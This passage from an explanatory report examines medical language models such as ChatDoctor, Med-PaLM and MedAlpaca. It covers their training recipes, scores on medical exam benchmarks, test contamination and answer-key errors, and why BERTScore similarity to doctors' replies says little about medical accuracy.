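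1. A prompt tells ChatDoctor to extract keywords from the patient's question.
2. A search program looks for those words in Wikipedia or the disease table and returns the best matches.
3. The program divides the text it has found into equal sections and ranks them by how many keywords each contains.
4. ChatDoctor reads the top five sections one after another and summarizes whatever seems relevant in each.
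5. A final prompt gives ChatDoctor the question and the summaries, and it writes the answer.

The model therefore runs seven times for each question, once for the keywords, five times for the sections and once for the answer. It has to read the text in sections because it can take in only a limited amount at a time. For the disease table, the project's instructions describe a slightly different routine, in which the model reads the entries in batches and picks out those that might help.

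The search matches words, not meanings. If a patient writes that it hurts to brush her hair, the program will not match this to an entry that lists "scalp tenderness" unless ChatDoctor chooses those words as keywords. A mistake in step 1 also affects the final answer, because the model receives only the pages that the search returns. Med-PaLM 2's chain of retrieval searched for evidence on the claims in a draft answer, whereas ChatDoctor's search uses only the question.

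None of these steps involved further training. The HealthCareMagic data contains no examples of extracting keywords or summarizing a page, so the model's ability to follow such prompts must come from pretraining and the Alpaca stage. Later writers have sometimes confused the sources ChatDoctor consults with its training data. Sun, for instance, says it was trained on Wikipedia and the disease database, although the model only consulted them when it answered. The project's own instructions say that the model was trained on a large body of medical literature and improves as more patients use it, but neither is part of the training that the paper describes.

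### What retrieval added in the Mpox and Daybue examples

Li and colleagues demonstrated the full system with the two terms that ChatGPT did not recognize, Mpox and Daybue. When asked which tests doctors use for Mpox, ChatDoctor found the Wikipedia article and listed the tests. After another search, it correctly stated what Daybue is used for.

Fine-tuning cannot explain ChatDoctor's answer about Daybue. Meta released LLaMA the month before US regulators approved Daybue, a treatment for the genetic disorder Rett syndrome, and Li and colleagues posted their first preprint within weeks of the approval. They also state that the word "Mpox" does not appear in the training conversations. The World Health Organization adopted that name only in November 2022, so LLaMA may well have learned about monkeypox in pretraining and lacked only the new name. In both cases, the system got the decisive information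 from the page it looked up.

ChatDoctor had both medical fine-tuning and a search tool, while ChatGPT had neither, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Running ChatDoctor on the same questions without retrieval would have shown what the search contributed. Giving the same Wikipedia text to ChatGPT, or to LLaMA after only the Alpaca stage, would have shown whether medical fine-tuning affected how well a model used the text. Li and colleagues report none of these runs for the two questions. A general model given the article could probably have answered both questions.

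The third example is harder to interpret because either fine-tuning or retrieval, or both, could have helped. When asked about otitis, or ear inflammation, ChatGPT gave a general answer and ChatDoctor, again after a search, gave a more specific one about treatment. Ear infections are common, so the training conversations very likely include many about them.

The Mpox and Daybue questions also have little to do with diagnosis, because each contains the name to look up. A patient with a new rash would not know to type "Mpox", so the system would have to find the right article from "fever and blisters", which is a much harder search. Evidence of what fine-tuning contributed has to come from other tests, mainly the team's measurements of how closely ChatDoctor's replies resembled those of doctors on iCliniq.

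### Exam questions, flashcards and research papers

MedAlpaca, also from 2023, used the same general method as ChatDoctor but with different data. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on medical tasks that included examination questions and students' flashcards. The flashcard set alone has about 34,000 items, according to rahul2001's list *medical data* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

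A typical flashcard describes a woman who has recently given birth and has pain on the side of her wrist that worsens when she grips her thumb and bends the wrist. The answer is De Quervain tenosynovitis, an inflammation around the tendons of the thumb. Unlike a reply from HealthCareMagic, the answer on such a card is settled textbook knowledge. But the card contains only the relevant facts, already in medical terms, so the model gets no practice with a patient who rambles or leaves something out. Some of the other tasks have little to do with patients. In one type, the model writes a title for a research abstract, and at least one of the abstracts is about the shape of peaches.

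*MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two other projects that relied on continued pretraining. The developers of PMC-LLaMA trained LLaMA-7B further on 4.8 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The Meditron team did the same with models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, using 48.1 billion tokens of articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines, roughly 1,500 times as much text as in the HealthCareMagic conversations.

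A model can learn from such texts about rare diseases that patients seldom mention on a website. A guideline on giant cell arteritis, for example, is likely to mention jaw pain, the danger to sight and the need for steroids close together. But the model practises writing articles rather than answering people, so developers usually add a tuning stage afterwards. PMC-LLaMA's was large, with about 514,000 items in its instruction set compared with 112,000 in ChatDoctor's, according to lavita's *Medical Instruction Tuning Datasets*, another list on Hugging Face.

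| Recipe | Models | Material | What the model practises | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on consultations | ChatDoctor | About 100,000 patients' messages with doctors' replies | Replying to patients in their own words | Confirmed diagnoses and follow-up questions |
| Tuning on exam questions and flashcards | MedAlpaca | Prepared questions with accepted answers | Recalling the accepted answer | Patients' own wording and incomplete histories |
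| Continued pretraining | PMC-LLaMA, Meditron | Research papers; for Meditron also guidelines | Predicting professional medical text | Requests and replies, which need a later stage |

The type of text does not determine how a model is trained on it. *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the MedDialog consultations among pretraining material. A model pretrained on them would learn to predict the patients' messages as well as the doctors' replies.

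### Recipes in use in 2026

Developers now often use several of these methods in sequence. Rahman and colleagues call continued pretraining the dominant method for building medical models, and they followed it with two more stages when training their own MedLLM, from July 2026. MedLLM has only 0.1 billion parameters, and the team trained it from scratch on general text before starting the medical training.

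For the medical pretraining, the researchers used general web text instead of collecting papers. They cut the text into passages of about 1,000 words, compared each passage with questions from three medical question sets, including MedQA, and kept the passages most similar in meaning, about 3 billion tokens in total. They then tuned a separate copy of the model on each question set.

MedLLM's last training stage was direct preference optimization, which neither ChatDoctor nor Med-PaLM used. This method trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Rahman and colleagues paired each correct exam answer with each of the wrong ones. ChatDoctor was trained on only one reply to each patient's message, with no indication of whether the reply was right. The extra stage made MedLLM much more confident in correct answers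 relative to wrong ones but changed its accuracy only a little. Rahman and colleagues conclude that, in a model this small, the method sharpens distinctions the model can already make and does not add knowledge.

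## Scores on medical examination questions

The best-known results for Google's medical models are scores on multiple-choice examination questions. On MedQA, the most widely quoted set, Google's score rose from 67.6% in December 2022, with a model that had no medical tuning, to 86.5% in 2023. A general model from OpenAI came within half a point of the higher score. ChatDoctor did only a little better than guessing.

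### The question sets

MultiMedQA, the collection Google assembled to test Med-PaLM, includes four sets of multiple-choice questions. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and Winther, 2022) lists human scores for three of them, and other researchers also use these scores for comparison.

| Set | Task | Questions Google used | Score from guessing | Human marks |
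|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing-style questions, usually with four options | 1,273 | 25% | Pass 60%, expert 87% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance questions, four options | 4,183 | 25% | Pass 50%, expert 90% |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, from a research summary | 500 | 33% | Expert 78% |
| MMLU, medical parts | Questions in six subjects, four options | 1,089 | 25% | None listed |

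One MedQA question describes a 65-year-old man with increasing stiffness in his arms and legs, slow movement, a shuffling walk and a hand tremor that is worse at rest. An antiviral drug relieves his symptoms, and the candidate must choose the drug from amantadine, ribavirin, acyclovir, levodopa and zidovudine. Flan-PaLM correctly chose amantadine, with the explanation that levodopa also treats Parkinson's disease but is not an antiviral, and that the other three are antivirals with no use in Parkinson's. The candidate has to recognise the disease to answer the question but does not have to name it.

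MedMCQA questions cover 21 subjects. In one, candidates choose which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so researchers normally use the validation set of 4,183 questions instead.

Each PubMedQA question comes with the evidence for answering it. In one item, the model is given a summary of 88 bowel examinations, and the question is whether the procedure works and is safe outside a specialist centre.

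MMLU is a general test with 57 subjects, of which Google used anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Some of these questions require a diagnosis, such as the most likely cause of a firm, mobile breast lump in a 19-year-old. Others have little to do with patients, such as a college medicine question about what mainly determines success in sport.

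### The 2022 results and a common mix-up

Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best of 50.3%. The earlier score came from PubMedGPT, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. Flan-PaLM is a general model 200 times as large. Its lead was smaller on MedMCQA, where it scored 57.6% and the previous best was 52.9%. On PubMedQA it scored 79.0%, less than a point above the previous best. When Singhal and colleagues tested it on the harder version of MedQA, which has five options per question, its score fell to 62.0%.

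The 67.6% score belongs to Flan-PaLM with self-consistency, before any medical tuning, though people often credit it to Med-PaLM. The 67.2% that Google later quoted for Med-PaLM comes from the side experiment with examination questions. The two scores differ by about five questions out of 1,273.

In the abstract of the Med-PaLM 2 preprint, Singhal and colleagues name Med-PaLM as the first model to exceed the passing score on MedQA, but in the introduction they name Flan-PaLM.

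### Where Flan-PaLM's score came from

Singhal and colleagues tested PaLM and Flan-PaLM in three sizes, with a few sample questions and answers in each prompt. They then tried two other ways of running the largest Flan-PaLM. All figures below are percentages.

| Model and method | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 25.7 | 26.7 | 34.0 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 40.9 | 43.4 | 57.8 |
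| PaLM, 540 billion | 58.9 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion | 35.4 | 34.5 | 67.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 46.1 | 46.2 | 77.2 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 60.3 | 56.5 | 79.0 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion, one reasoned answer | 60.3 | 53.6 | 77.2 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion, self-consistency | 67.6 | 57.6 | 75.2 |

Most of the improvement in MedQA scores came from model size. Flan-PaLM rose from 35.4% at 8 billion parameters to 60.3% at 540 billion, a gain of 24.9 points. Instruction tuning added 9.7 points to the smallest model but only 1.4 to the largest. Self-consistency then added 7.3 points, and four repeats of the whole test with it produced nearly the same score.

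On PubMedQA, however, the largest PaLM did slightly worse than the middle-sized one, and the smallest Flan-PaLM beat both. Each question comes with a research summary that contains the facts needed to answer it, so a high score is weak evidence of medical knowledge.

### Withholding uncertain answers

Exam scoring does not reward a model for saying "I don't know". Singhal and colleagues tested a simple way to let Flan-PaLM abstain. They sampled 41 reasoned answers to each MedQA question and measured confidence by how many chose the most common option. When they withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%.

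The model would answer about 700 of the 1,273 questions and get about 578 right. If its accuracy on the full set was close to 67.6%, the withheld answers would include roughly 290 wrong ones and 283 right ones. The method would therefore withhold about 70% of the wrong answers, but also a third of the correct ones.

About 122 of the answers the model gave, or roughly one in six, would still be wrong. On these questions, most of the samples gave the same wrong answer. Agreement among a model's answers is useful for deciding which cases to pass to a doctor, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently.

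### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4-base

Med-PaLM 2's best MedQA score was 86.5%, from the variant that Google fine-tuned on MedQA alone. OpenAI's GPT-4-base scored 86.1%. OpenAI did not offer this model as a product. It was a version of the general model GPT-4 from before the company trained it to behave as an assistant.

The gap is about five questions:

(0.865 − 0.861) × 1,273 ≈ 5

Singhal and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 84.5% to 88.3% for Med-PaLM 2 and 84.1% to 88.0% for GPT-4-base. The intervals overlap almost completely, so another set of similar questions could easily have put GPT-4-base ahead.

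The results on the other question sets are just as close. Across all nine sets (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the six MMLU subjects), Med-PaLM 2's best result was higher than GPT-4-base's on four and lower on four, and the two models tied on MMLU clinical knowledge.

The two models were tested with different methods. GPT-4-base had five sample questions in its prompt and used no vote among multiple answers. Under that method, the unified Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%, according to the preprint. Self-consistency raised this to 83.7% and ensemble refinement to 85.4%. With similar prompting, the medical model therefore scored 6.4 points lower than the general one, a difference of about 81 questions, which is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4-base might also have improved with a vote.

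The public version of GPT-4 scored 81.4%, almost five points below GPT-4-base. Training a model to be a helpful assistant can apparently lower its exam score, and Med-PaLM 2 reached its score even though it was trained partly on written answers for the public. Still, these results don't suggest that medical fine-tuning was necessary for a top exam score in 2023.

### ChatDoctor's scores

Other teams have tested ChatDoctor on examination questions, usually to compare it with their own models. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-LLaMA*, told it to choose an option and gave it no sample questions. They warn that their comparison is not completely fair and treat the other models' scores as reference points. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BioInstruct*, also tested it without sample questions. Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *M-QALM*, included one solved question in the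 prompt because the models then followed the answer format more closely.

| Team | Sample questions in prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | None | 33.9% | 31.1% | 54.3% |
| Tran and colleagues | None | 30.9% | 31.0% | 63.1% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | One | 31.3% | 29.4% | 67.4% |

All three MedQA scores are far below the 60% pass mark and not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A standard correction for guessing shows how little knowledge they represent. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among four options, its score s will be

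s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (s − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

For ChatDoctor, k is between 8% and 12%. For Flan-PaLM, which scored 67.6%, k is 57%. The formula is crude, since a candidate may be able to rule out two options without knowing the answer, but it makes the difference between the models easier to see.

The PubMedQA scores for the same model vary by 13 points. One reason may be that Wu and colleagues used all 1,000 expert-labelled questions, while Subramanian and colleagues used 500 of them. The prompt probably matters too. Sun notes that language models sometimes add an explanation to their choice or refuse to choose, so a person has to check the output. This could be a particular problem for ChatDoctor because the replies it was trained on are chatty.

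Sun reports a higher score for ChatDoctor, 41.9%, on a different set of questions from MedQA. Sun used 325 official sample questions for the three steps of the US licensing examination, after removing those with images. The small number of questions gives a margin of error of more than five percentage points either way. ChatGPT scored 58.8% on this set and 57.0% on MedQA in Wu and colleagues' comparison, so easier questions alone probably don't explain ChatDoctor's better result. Sun's PubMedQA scores for ChatDoctor, ChatGPT and MedAlpaca are identical to those of Wu and colleagues, so they are probably not new measurements.

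Subramanian and colleagues also tested ChatDoctor on the medical parts of MMLU, with five sample questions in the prompt. Its scores ranged from 32.4% in college medicine to 55.0% in medical genetics, which has only 100 questions.

ChatDoctor's low marks are unsurprising because its training included no examination questions. MedAlpaca, a model of the same size whose developers trained it on exam questions and flashcards, scored 42.4% on MedQA in the same study. The low marks show that ChatDoctor recalled little textbook medicine on demand, but they don't directly measure how well it replied to patients, which its developers had trained it to do.

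### Questions the models may have seen before

The question sets are public, so test questions may have appeared in a model's pretraining data. For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues searched the base model's pretraining text for these questions. They counted a question as overlapping if any document contained the whole question or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. They left out the answer options because websites format and order them differently.

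"Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models", the Med-PaLM 2 paper, counted a test question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in the base model's training data. It found 12 overlapping questions in MedQA (0.9%) and 893 in MedMCQA (21.4%). The highest share was 48%, in MMLU's medical genetics questions. When the threshold was lowered to 120 characters, the share for MedQA rose to about 11%.

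Med-PaLM 2 scored 75.0% on the overlapping MedMCQA questions and 70.5% on the others. Of the nine sets, only MedMCQA showed a difference too large to attribute to chance, and that difference raised the total MedMCQA score by about one point. The model got 11 of the 12 overlapping MedQA questions right, but 12 questions are too few to change the total much. This kind of overlap therefore can't explain Med-PaLM 2's high scores.

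In this search, the team could not reliably tell whether a document gave the answer as well as the question, and only documents with both would help a model much. They searched the base model's pretraining text but not the 182,822 MedMCQA questions that Google later used for fine-tuning. Subramanian and colleagues found close counterparts in MedMCQA for 17 of the 100 MMLU genetics questions and 12 of the 265 on clinical knowledge. Training a model on MedMCQA may therefore have exposed it to close counterparts of these test questions.

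Subramanian and colleagues examined 12 questions, from three test sets, that a LLaMA 2 model had answered correctly only after training on exam questions. Each had a counterpart among the training questions. For seven, the counterpart was nearly identical and had the same answer, so the model could have memorized it. The other five would have required some clinical understanding.

Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models, so *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested for memorized questions by showing 14 models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. They were no less accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that most of their score did not depend on remembering the test.

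Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that the method is indirect. A model shown amantadine, levodopa and three antivirals could infer that the question is about an antiviral for Parkinson's disease without having seen it before. A model may also fail to reproduce a question it has seen.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of a model's answers are marked wrong because of errors in the test. Singhal and colleagues think most of the PubMedQA questions that Med-PaLM 2 still got wrong have unreliable labels. Humans score only 78.0% on this set, so a model that scores above 80% may be matching the labellers' habits more closely than another expert would.

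Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for questions whose answer keys might be wrong by selecting those that 12 models all missed and on which at least eight chose the same answer. Such agreement can mean that the key is wrong, but models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake, so a doctor has to check each question.

Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. If the key were wrong for 30 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, a candidate who answered every question correctly would score 97.6%, and a model could score higher only by guessing or remembering the wrong answers. Those 30 questions would make little difference to a model that scored 67.6%, since it would have missed more than 400.

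### What happens when the questions change

A candidate who understands a question should be able to answer it without seeing the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of cases written for exam preparation, and had the models write their own answers. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the models tested, judged whether each answer matched the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. It fell most for Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only medical models in the study.

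Guessing explains part of the fall from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer options are removed. A model that answers 50.9% of the questions correctly without options, and guesses the rest among four options, would score about 63%. Models probably gain some of the remaining 19 points by recognising a familiar answer or ruling out implausible ones. But some questions don't make sense without their options. The MedMCQA item "Epulis is?", for example, has many true answers besides the keyed one, "benign". The 50.9% is therefore likely to understate the models' medical knowledge, while the 82.3% overstates it.

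Other researchers keep the multiple-choice format but replace the correct answer with "none of the above". In the invented case of the woman with a headache and an aching jaw, the other choices would be migraine, tension headache and sinusitis. The model must then reject three plausible diagnoses, as a doctor must when a patient's illness is not the one that first came to mind. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), which covers multiple-choice tests in general, reports that accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% after such a change.

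*CLEAR* (2026) tests 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of clinical cases. The models were more likely to pick the correct answer when it was listed than to pick "None of the Above" when it was missing. The researchers call this gap a "humility deficit".

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also reports a substantial drop in scores on questions altered to have no correct option. The one exception was Med-Phi, a medical model that did better on the altered Polish questions than on the originals, but not on the English ones. The researchers suspect that a quirk of the scoring method caused this, since the model was built mainly for English.

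Even a change of prompt can alter the result. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested a model twice on 4,183 MedMCQA questions, once asking for the answer directly and once asking it to reason step by step first. The model got 1,511 questions right both times, 750 only when it answered directly and 512 only when it reasoned first. Its accuracy was therefore 54.1% with direct answers and 48.4% with reasoning. Although these scores differ by less than six points, the model was right with only one of the two prompts on 30% of the questions.

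The researchers also shuffled the options. When the correct artery in one anatomy question moved from B to A, the model no longer chose it. Someone who knew the artery would choose it whatever its letter. A single score doesn't show this instability, because the answers that become correct largely offset those that become wrong.

### Scores in 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models on MedQA in September 2026. Two general models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest score, 94.7%. All 14 models passed the 60% mark, and the lowest score was 67.5%. Flan-PaLM had needed 540 billion parameters and a vote among 11 answers to reach almost exactly that score in 2022.

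A model that scores 94.7% on MedQA gets about 67 questions wrong, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those. By the usual calculation for independent samples, two models near this level must differ by about 1.7 points, or 22 questions, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. MedQA is therefore no longer much use for ranking the leading models. MedBullets is harder, but its 303 questions are too few to separate the top two models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.1% and Qwen 3.7 Plus 87.8%, a difference of four questions.

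MedQA can still separate strong models from weaker ones. Across the four question sets in the study, the smaller model from each company scored 8.7 points below the larger one on average, and only two of the six smaller models beat the 87% expert mark on MedQA. Such comparisons are useful to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers to keep patient records in-house. MedQA can also show whether compressing a model or training it for another purpose has damaged its medical knowledge.

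### Why an exam mark is not a rate of correct diagnosis

Many MedQA questions don't ask for a diagnosis, so a score of 94.7% doesn't mean that a model diagnoses 94.7% of patients correctly. Google's prompt for MedQA contained five sample questions, and only one asks what disease explains a patient's findings. The others are about managing a pregnant woman's lithium treatment, the chemical signal that an anaesthetic blocks, the results of a drug trial, and the test that would confirm a newborn's condition. A model could improve its score by learning more pharmacology without getting better at diagnosis.

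Rare diseases also come up far more often in exams than among real patients, because examiners choose questions to cover a syllabus. Suppose a model recognises common conditions 98% of the time and rare ones 60% of the time. It would score 79% on an exam divided equally between the two. In a clinic where one patient in 50 has a rare condition, it would be right about 97% of the time but still miss four in ten of the patients with rare conditions. Calculating either percentage from the other requires knowing the mix of cases and the model's accuracy on each kind.

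Those calculations also assume that patients mention every fact an examiner would include, such as a tremor that is worse at rest.

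## Similarity between ChatDoctor's replies and doctors' replies

The claim that ChatDoctor answers patients better than ChatGPT rests mainly on a similarity score. Li and colleagues gave both models about 10,000 patient questions, chosen to cover a range of medical specialties, from iCliniq, a site whose conversations they had kept out of ChatDoctor's training. They used BERTScore to compare each answer with the iCliniq doctor's reply. ChatDoctor's answers matched slightly better, but that is evidence of greater accuracy only if the doctors were right and the score reflects medical content.

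### How BERTScore works

Older similarity measures count the words and phrases that two texts share, so they penalize a good paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example "people like foreign cars". Word counting puts "people like visiting places abroad" closer to it than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares vectors instead:

1. A language model such as BERT turns every token of both texts into a vector. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "cold" gets one vector in "a heavy cold" and another in "cold water".
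2. A program pairs each token of one text with each token of the other and computes their cosine similarity, (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|). This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. For each token, the program keeps only the best match in the other text.
4. It averages the best matches. The average over the model's tokens is precision, and the average over the doctor's tokens is recall.

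If the doctor's reply has m tokens x₁ … xₘ and the model's has n tokens y₁ … yₙ, then

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Precision falls when the model adds material that the doctor's reply lacks. Recall falls when the model leaves out something the doctor wrote.

### One negation, one disease name

Suppose the doctor writes "This is not cancer" and the model writes "This is cancer". The similarities below are invented. Each row is a word from the model's reply, and each column is a word from the doctor's.

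| | this | is | not | cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| cancer | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Averaging the best match in each row gives a precision of (0.96 + 0.95 + 0.94) ÷ 3 = 0.95, and averaging the best match in each column gives a recall of (0.96 + 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.94) ÷ 4 = 0.90. F1 is 0.92, although the two sentences contradict each other. The missing "not" lowers the score very little because it is only one of four words and its similarity to "is" is 0.75.

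A wrong disease name also lowers the score only slightly. If the doctor writes "This is probably sinusitis" and the model writes "This is probably migraine", the first three words match almost perfectly. The two disease names also have fairly similar vectors, because they appear in similar sentences. If the best matches are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.81, F1 is 0.93. "Your sinuses seem infected" is much closer to what the doctor meant, but it shares no words with the doctor's sentence. If its best matches averaged 0.78 in both directions, its F1 would be 0.78, lower than the score for the wrong diagnosis.

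Similarity measures have trouble with negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several tests of this. In one, researchers used BERTScore and related measures to compare sentences with their negated versions, and the similarity scores stayed high.

BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight. It would make a disease name count for more than "this" or "is", but it would add little weight to a word as common as "not". Li and colleagues do not mention using it.

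### The size of ChatDoctor's lead

The paper reports each average with its standard deviation, which describes how much scores vary from one reply to another.

| Measure | ChatGPT | ChatDoctor | Gap | Gap in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.8370 ± 0.0188 | 0.8444 ± 0.0185 | 0.0074 | 0.4 | 6.66 × 10⁻¹⁹⁵ |
| Recall | 0.8445 ± 0.0164 | 0.8451 ± 0.0157 | 0.0006 | 0.04 | 4.71 × 10⁻⁴ |
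| F1 | 0.8406 ± 0.0143 | 0.8446 ± 0.0138 | 0.0040 | 0.3 | 2.14 × 10⁻¹¹¹ |

These gaps are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ChatDoctor reply would have a higher F1 than a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply about 58% of the time, and a higher recall 51% of the time.

The p-values are tiny because the sample is large. A p-value measures how surprising a gap would be if the true average gap were zero, and the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If the two models' scores on a question were unrelated, the standard error of the F1 gap would be about

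√(0.0143² + 0.0138²) ÷ √10,000 ≈ 0.0002.

The observed gap is 20 times the standard error, so chance doesn't plausibly explain it. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 0.002 and the same gap would be borderline significant. The p-values show that ChatDoctor's replies are closer to the doctors' on average, but not that a patient would notice the difference.

Scores of 0.84 also sound better than they are. The software's page, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, acknowledges that good and bad texts get very similar raw scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version in which b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, becomes zero:

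rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

In the page's example, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies that b is about 0.83 for the default English model. With that value, ChatDoctor's rescaled score would be about 0.08 and ChatGPT's about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures are only rough because Li and colleagues do not specify which version of BERT they used. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, "who are you" and "look at the dogs" get a raw score of 0.86, which is higher than ChatDoctor's average.

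### Style and disclaimers

Nearly all of the F1 gap comes from precision. ChatGPT's replies covered the doctors' wording almost as well as ChatDoctor's did, but they contained more text with no close counterpart in the doctors' replies.

Disclaimers are probably part of the reason. In two of the four conversations that Li and colleagues print, ChatGPT begins by explaining that it is an AI language model and cannot give a diagnosis. No iCliniq doctor would write that, so it lowers precision even if the medical advice after it is sound.

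ChatDoctor had an advantage in style over ChatGPT because it was trained on doctors' replies from a similar website. The paper does not report asking ChatGPT to answer in that style, or scoring its replies with the disclaimers removed. Either step would have shown how much of ChatDoctor's lead came from medical knowledge.

The doctors' replies are a weak standard too. Li and colleagues call them "ground truth" but, as with the training replies, do not report checking them against a later diagnosis.

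### Four patients

The printed conversations show what the three sources of advice looked like side by side.

| Patient | iCliniq doctor | ChatGPT | ChatDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided headache with a heavy cold; fears a brain tumour | Sinusitis; scan the brain and sinuses | Tension headache or migraine; painkillers; see a doctor, urgently if there is weakness, numbness or a change in vision | Sinusitis; no need to worry about a tumour; X-ray |
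| White lump by the tonsil for months; asks if it is cancer | X-ray to rule out a tonsil stone; mouthwash for a week; then perhaps remove and examine the tonsil | Cyst, inflamed lymph node or oral cancer; see a specialist | Enlarged lymph nodes, perhaps from tuberculosis; see a specialist; biopsy if treatment fails |
| Sharp back pain since a shoulder press, also on breathing; asks about urgent care | Muscle strain; ibuprofen and rest; immediate help if the pain disturbs breathing | Yes, seek urgent care; possible rib or back injury | Muscle strain; ibuprofen, warmth and rest; will pass in a few days |
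| Sudden blurred vision in one eye, past retinal detachments, now in a jungle | Possible new detachment; get to a hospital at once | Possible new detachment; see an eye specialist as soon as possible | Probable retinal problem; see an ophthalmologist soon |

For the patient with back pain, ChatDoctor's answer was closer to the doctor's than ChatGPT's was, as Li and colleagues note. A strain is a reasonable first guess, because the pain began during a lift and gets worse when the patient turns. But sharp pain on breathing can also come from a collapsed lung or a blood clot in the lung, and nobody had listened to the patient's chest.

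ChatDoctor told the patient that the symptoms were "not related to any organic pathology" and named no warning sign that should send them to hospital. The doctor named one in a sentence that makes up 14 of the reply's roughly 93 words, so leaving it out can have only a limited effect on recall. If the match scores for those words were 0.05 lower, recall would fall by less than 0.01.

ChatGPT's advice would send many people with a pulled muscle to urgent care unnecessarily, but it would also send the few who have something dangerous. Which advice is better depends on how often such pain is serious and how much harm a delay would do, and BERTScore doesn't measure either.

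In the headache case, Li and colleagues fault ChatGPT for not agreeing with the doctor about the cause. But the patient had had the same one-sided headache twice before and mentioned no cold either time, which fits migraine at least as well as sinusitis. ChatDoctor advised setting migraine aside. The doctor doubted a tumour, reasoning that tumour headaches affect both sides. That reasoning is also unreliable, because a tumour can cause pain on one side, but the doctor did at least recommend a brain scan.

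Two of the paper's captions misdescribe the conversations. According to the caption on the white lump, all three replies suggested enlarged lymph nodes, but the doctor's reply never mentions lymph nodes. According to the caption on blurred vision, ChatGPT did not speculate about the cause, but its reply suggested a possible new retinal detachment. ChatGPT was also closer than ChatDoctor to the doctor on urgency, which mattered most for that patient because the doctor warned that the chance of saving sight depends on how soon surgery takes place. The paper does not report individual BERTScores for the printed examples.

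Li and colleagues warn that ChatDoctor can give wrong answers, and that language models can produce false positives and false negatives when they make diagnoses alone. They want automated reference checks and review by human experts, and they consider it safer for now to use such models to assist doctors in face-to-face consultations. In the abstract, they nevertheless report "substantial improvements in the accuracy" of ChatDoctor's responses once it could look up information, but they did not count how many of its replies were medically correct.

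### Checks against clinicians' judgment

Li and colleagues justify their choice of BERTScore partly by its close agreement with human judgment. The original evidence for that agreement came from 363 systems that translated text or described pictures. A good translation has to mean the same as the reference, but two good replies to a patient can differ a great deal, since one doctor may begin with a test and another with a treatment.

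*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared BERTScore with experts' ratings of medical answers. The average correlation was 0.41 for the public's health questions, 0.33 for questions about skin problems and 0.22 for questions about wounds, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.38 to 0.39 with the experts' on the same three sets, so BERTScore did about as well on general health questions and clearly worse on wounds.

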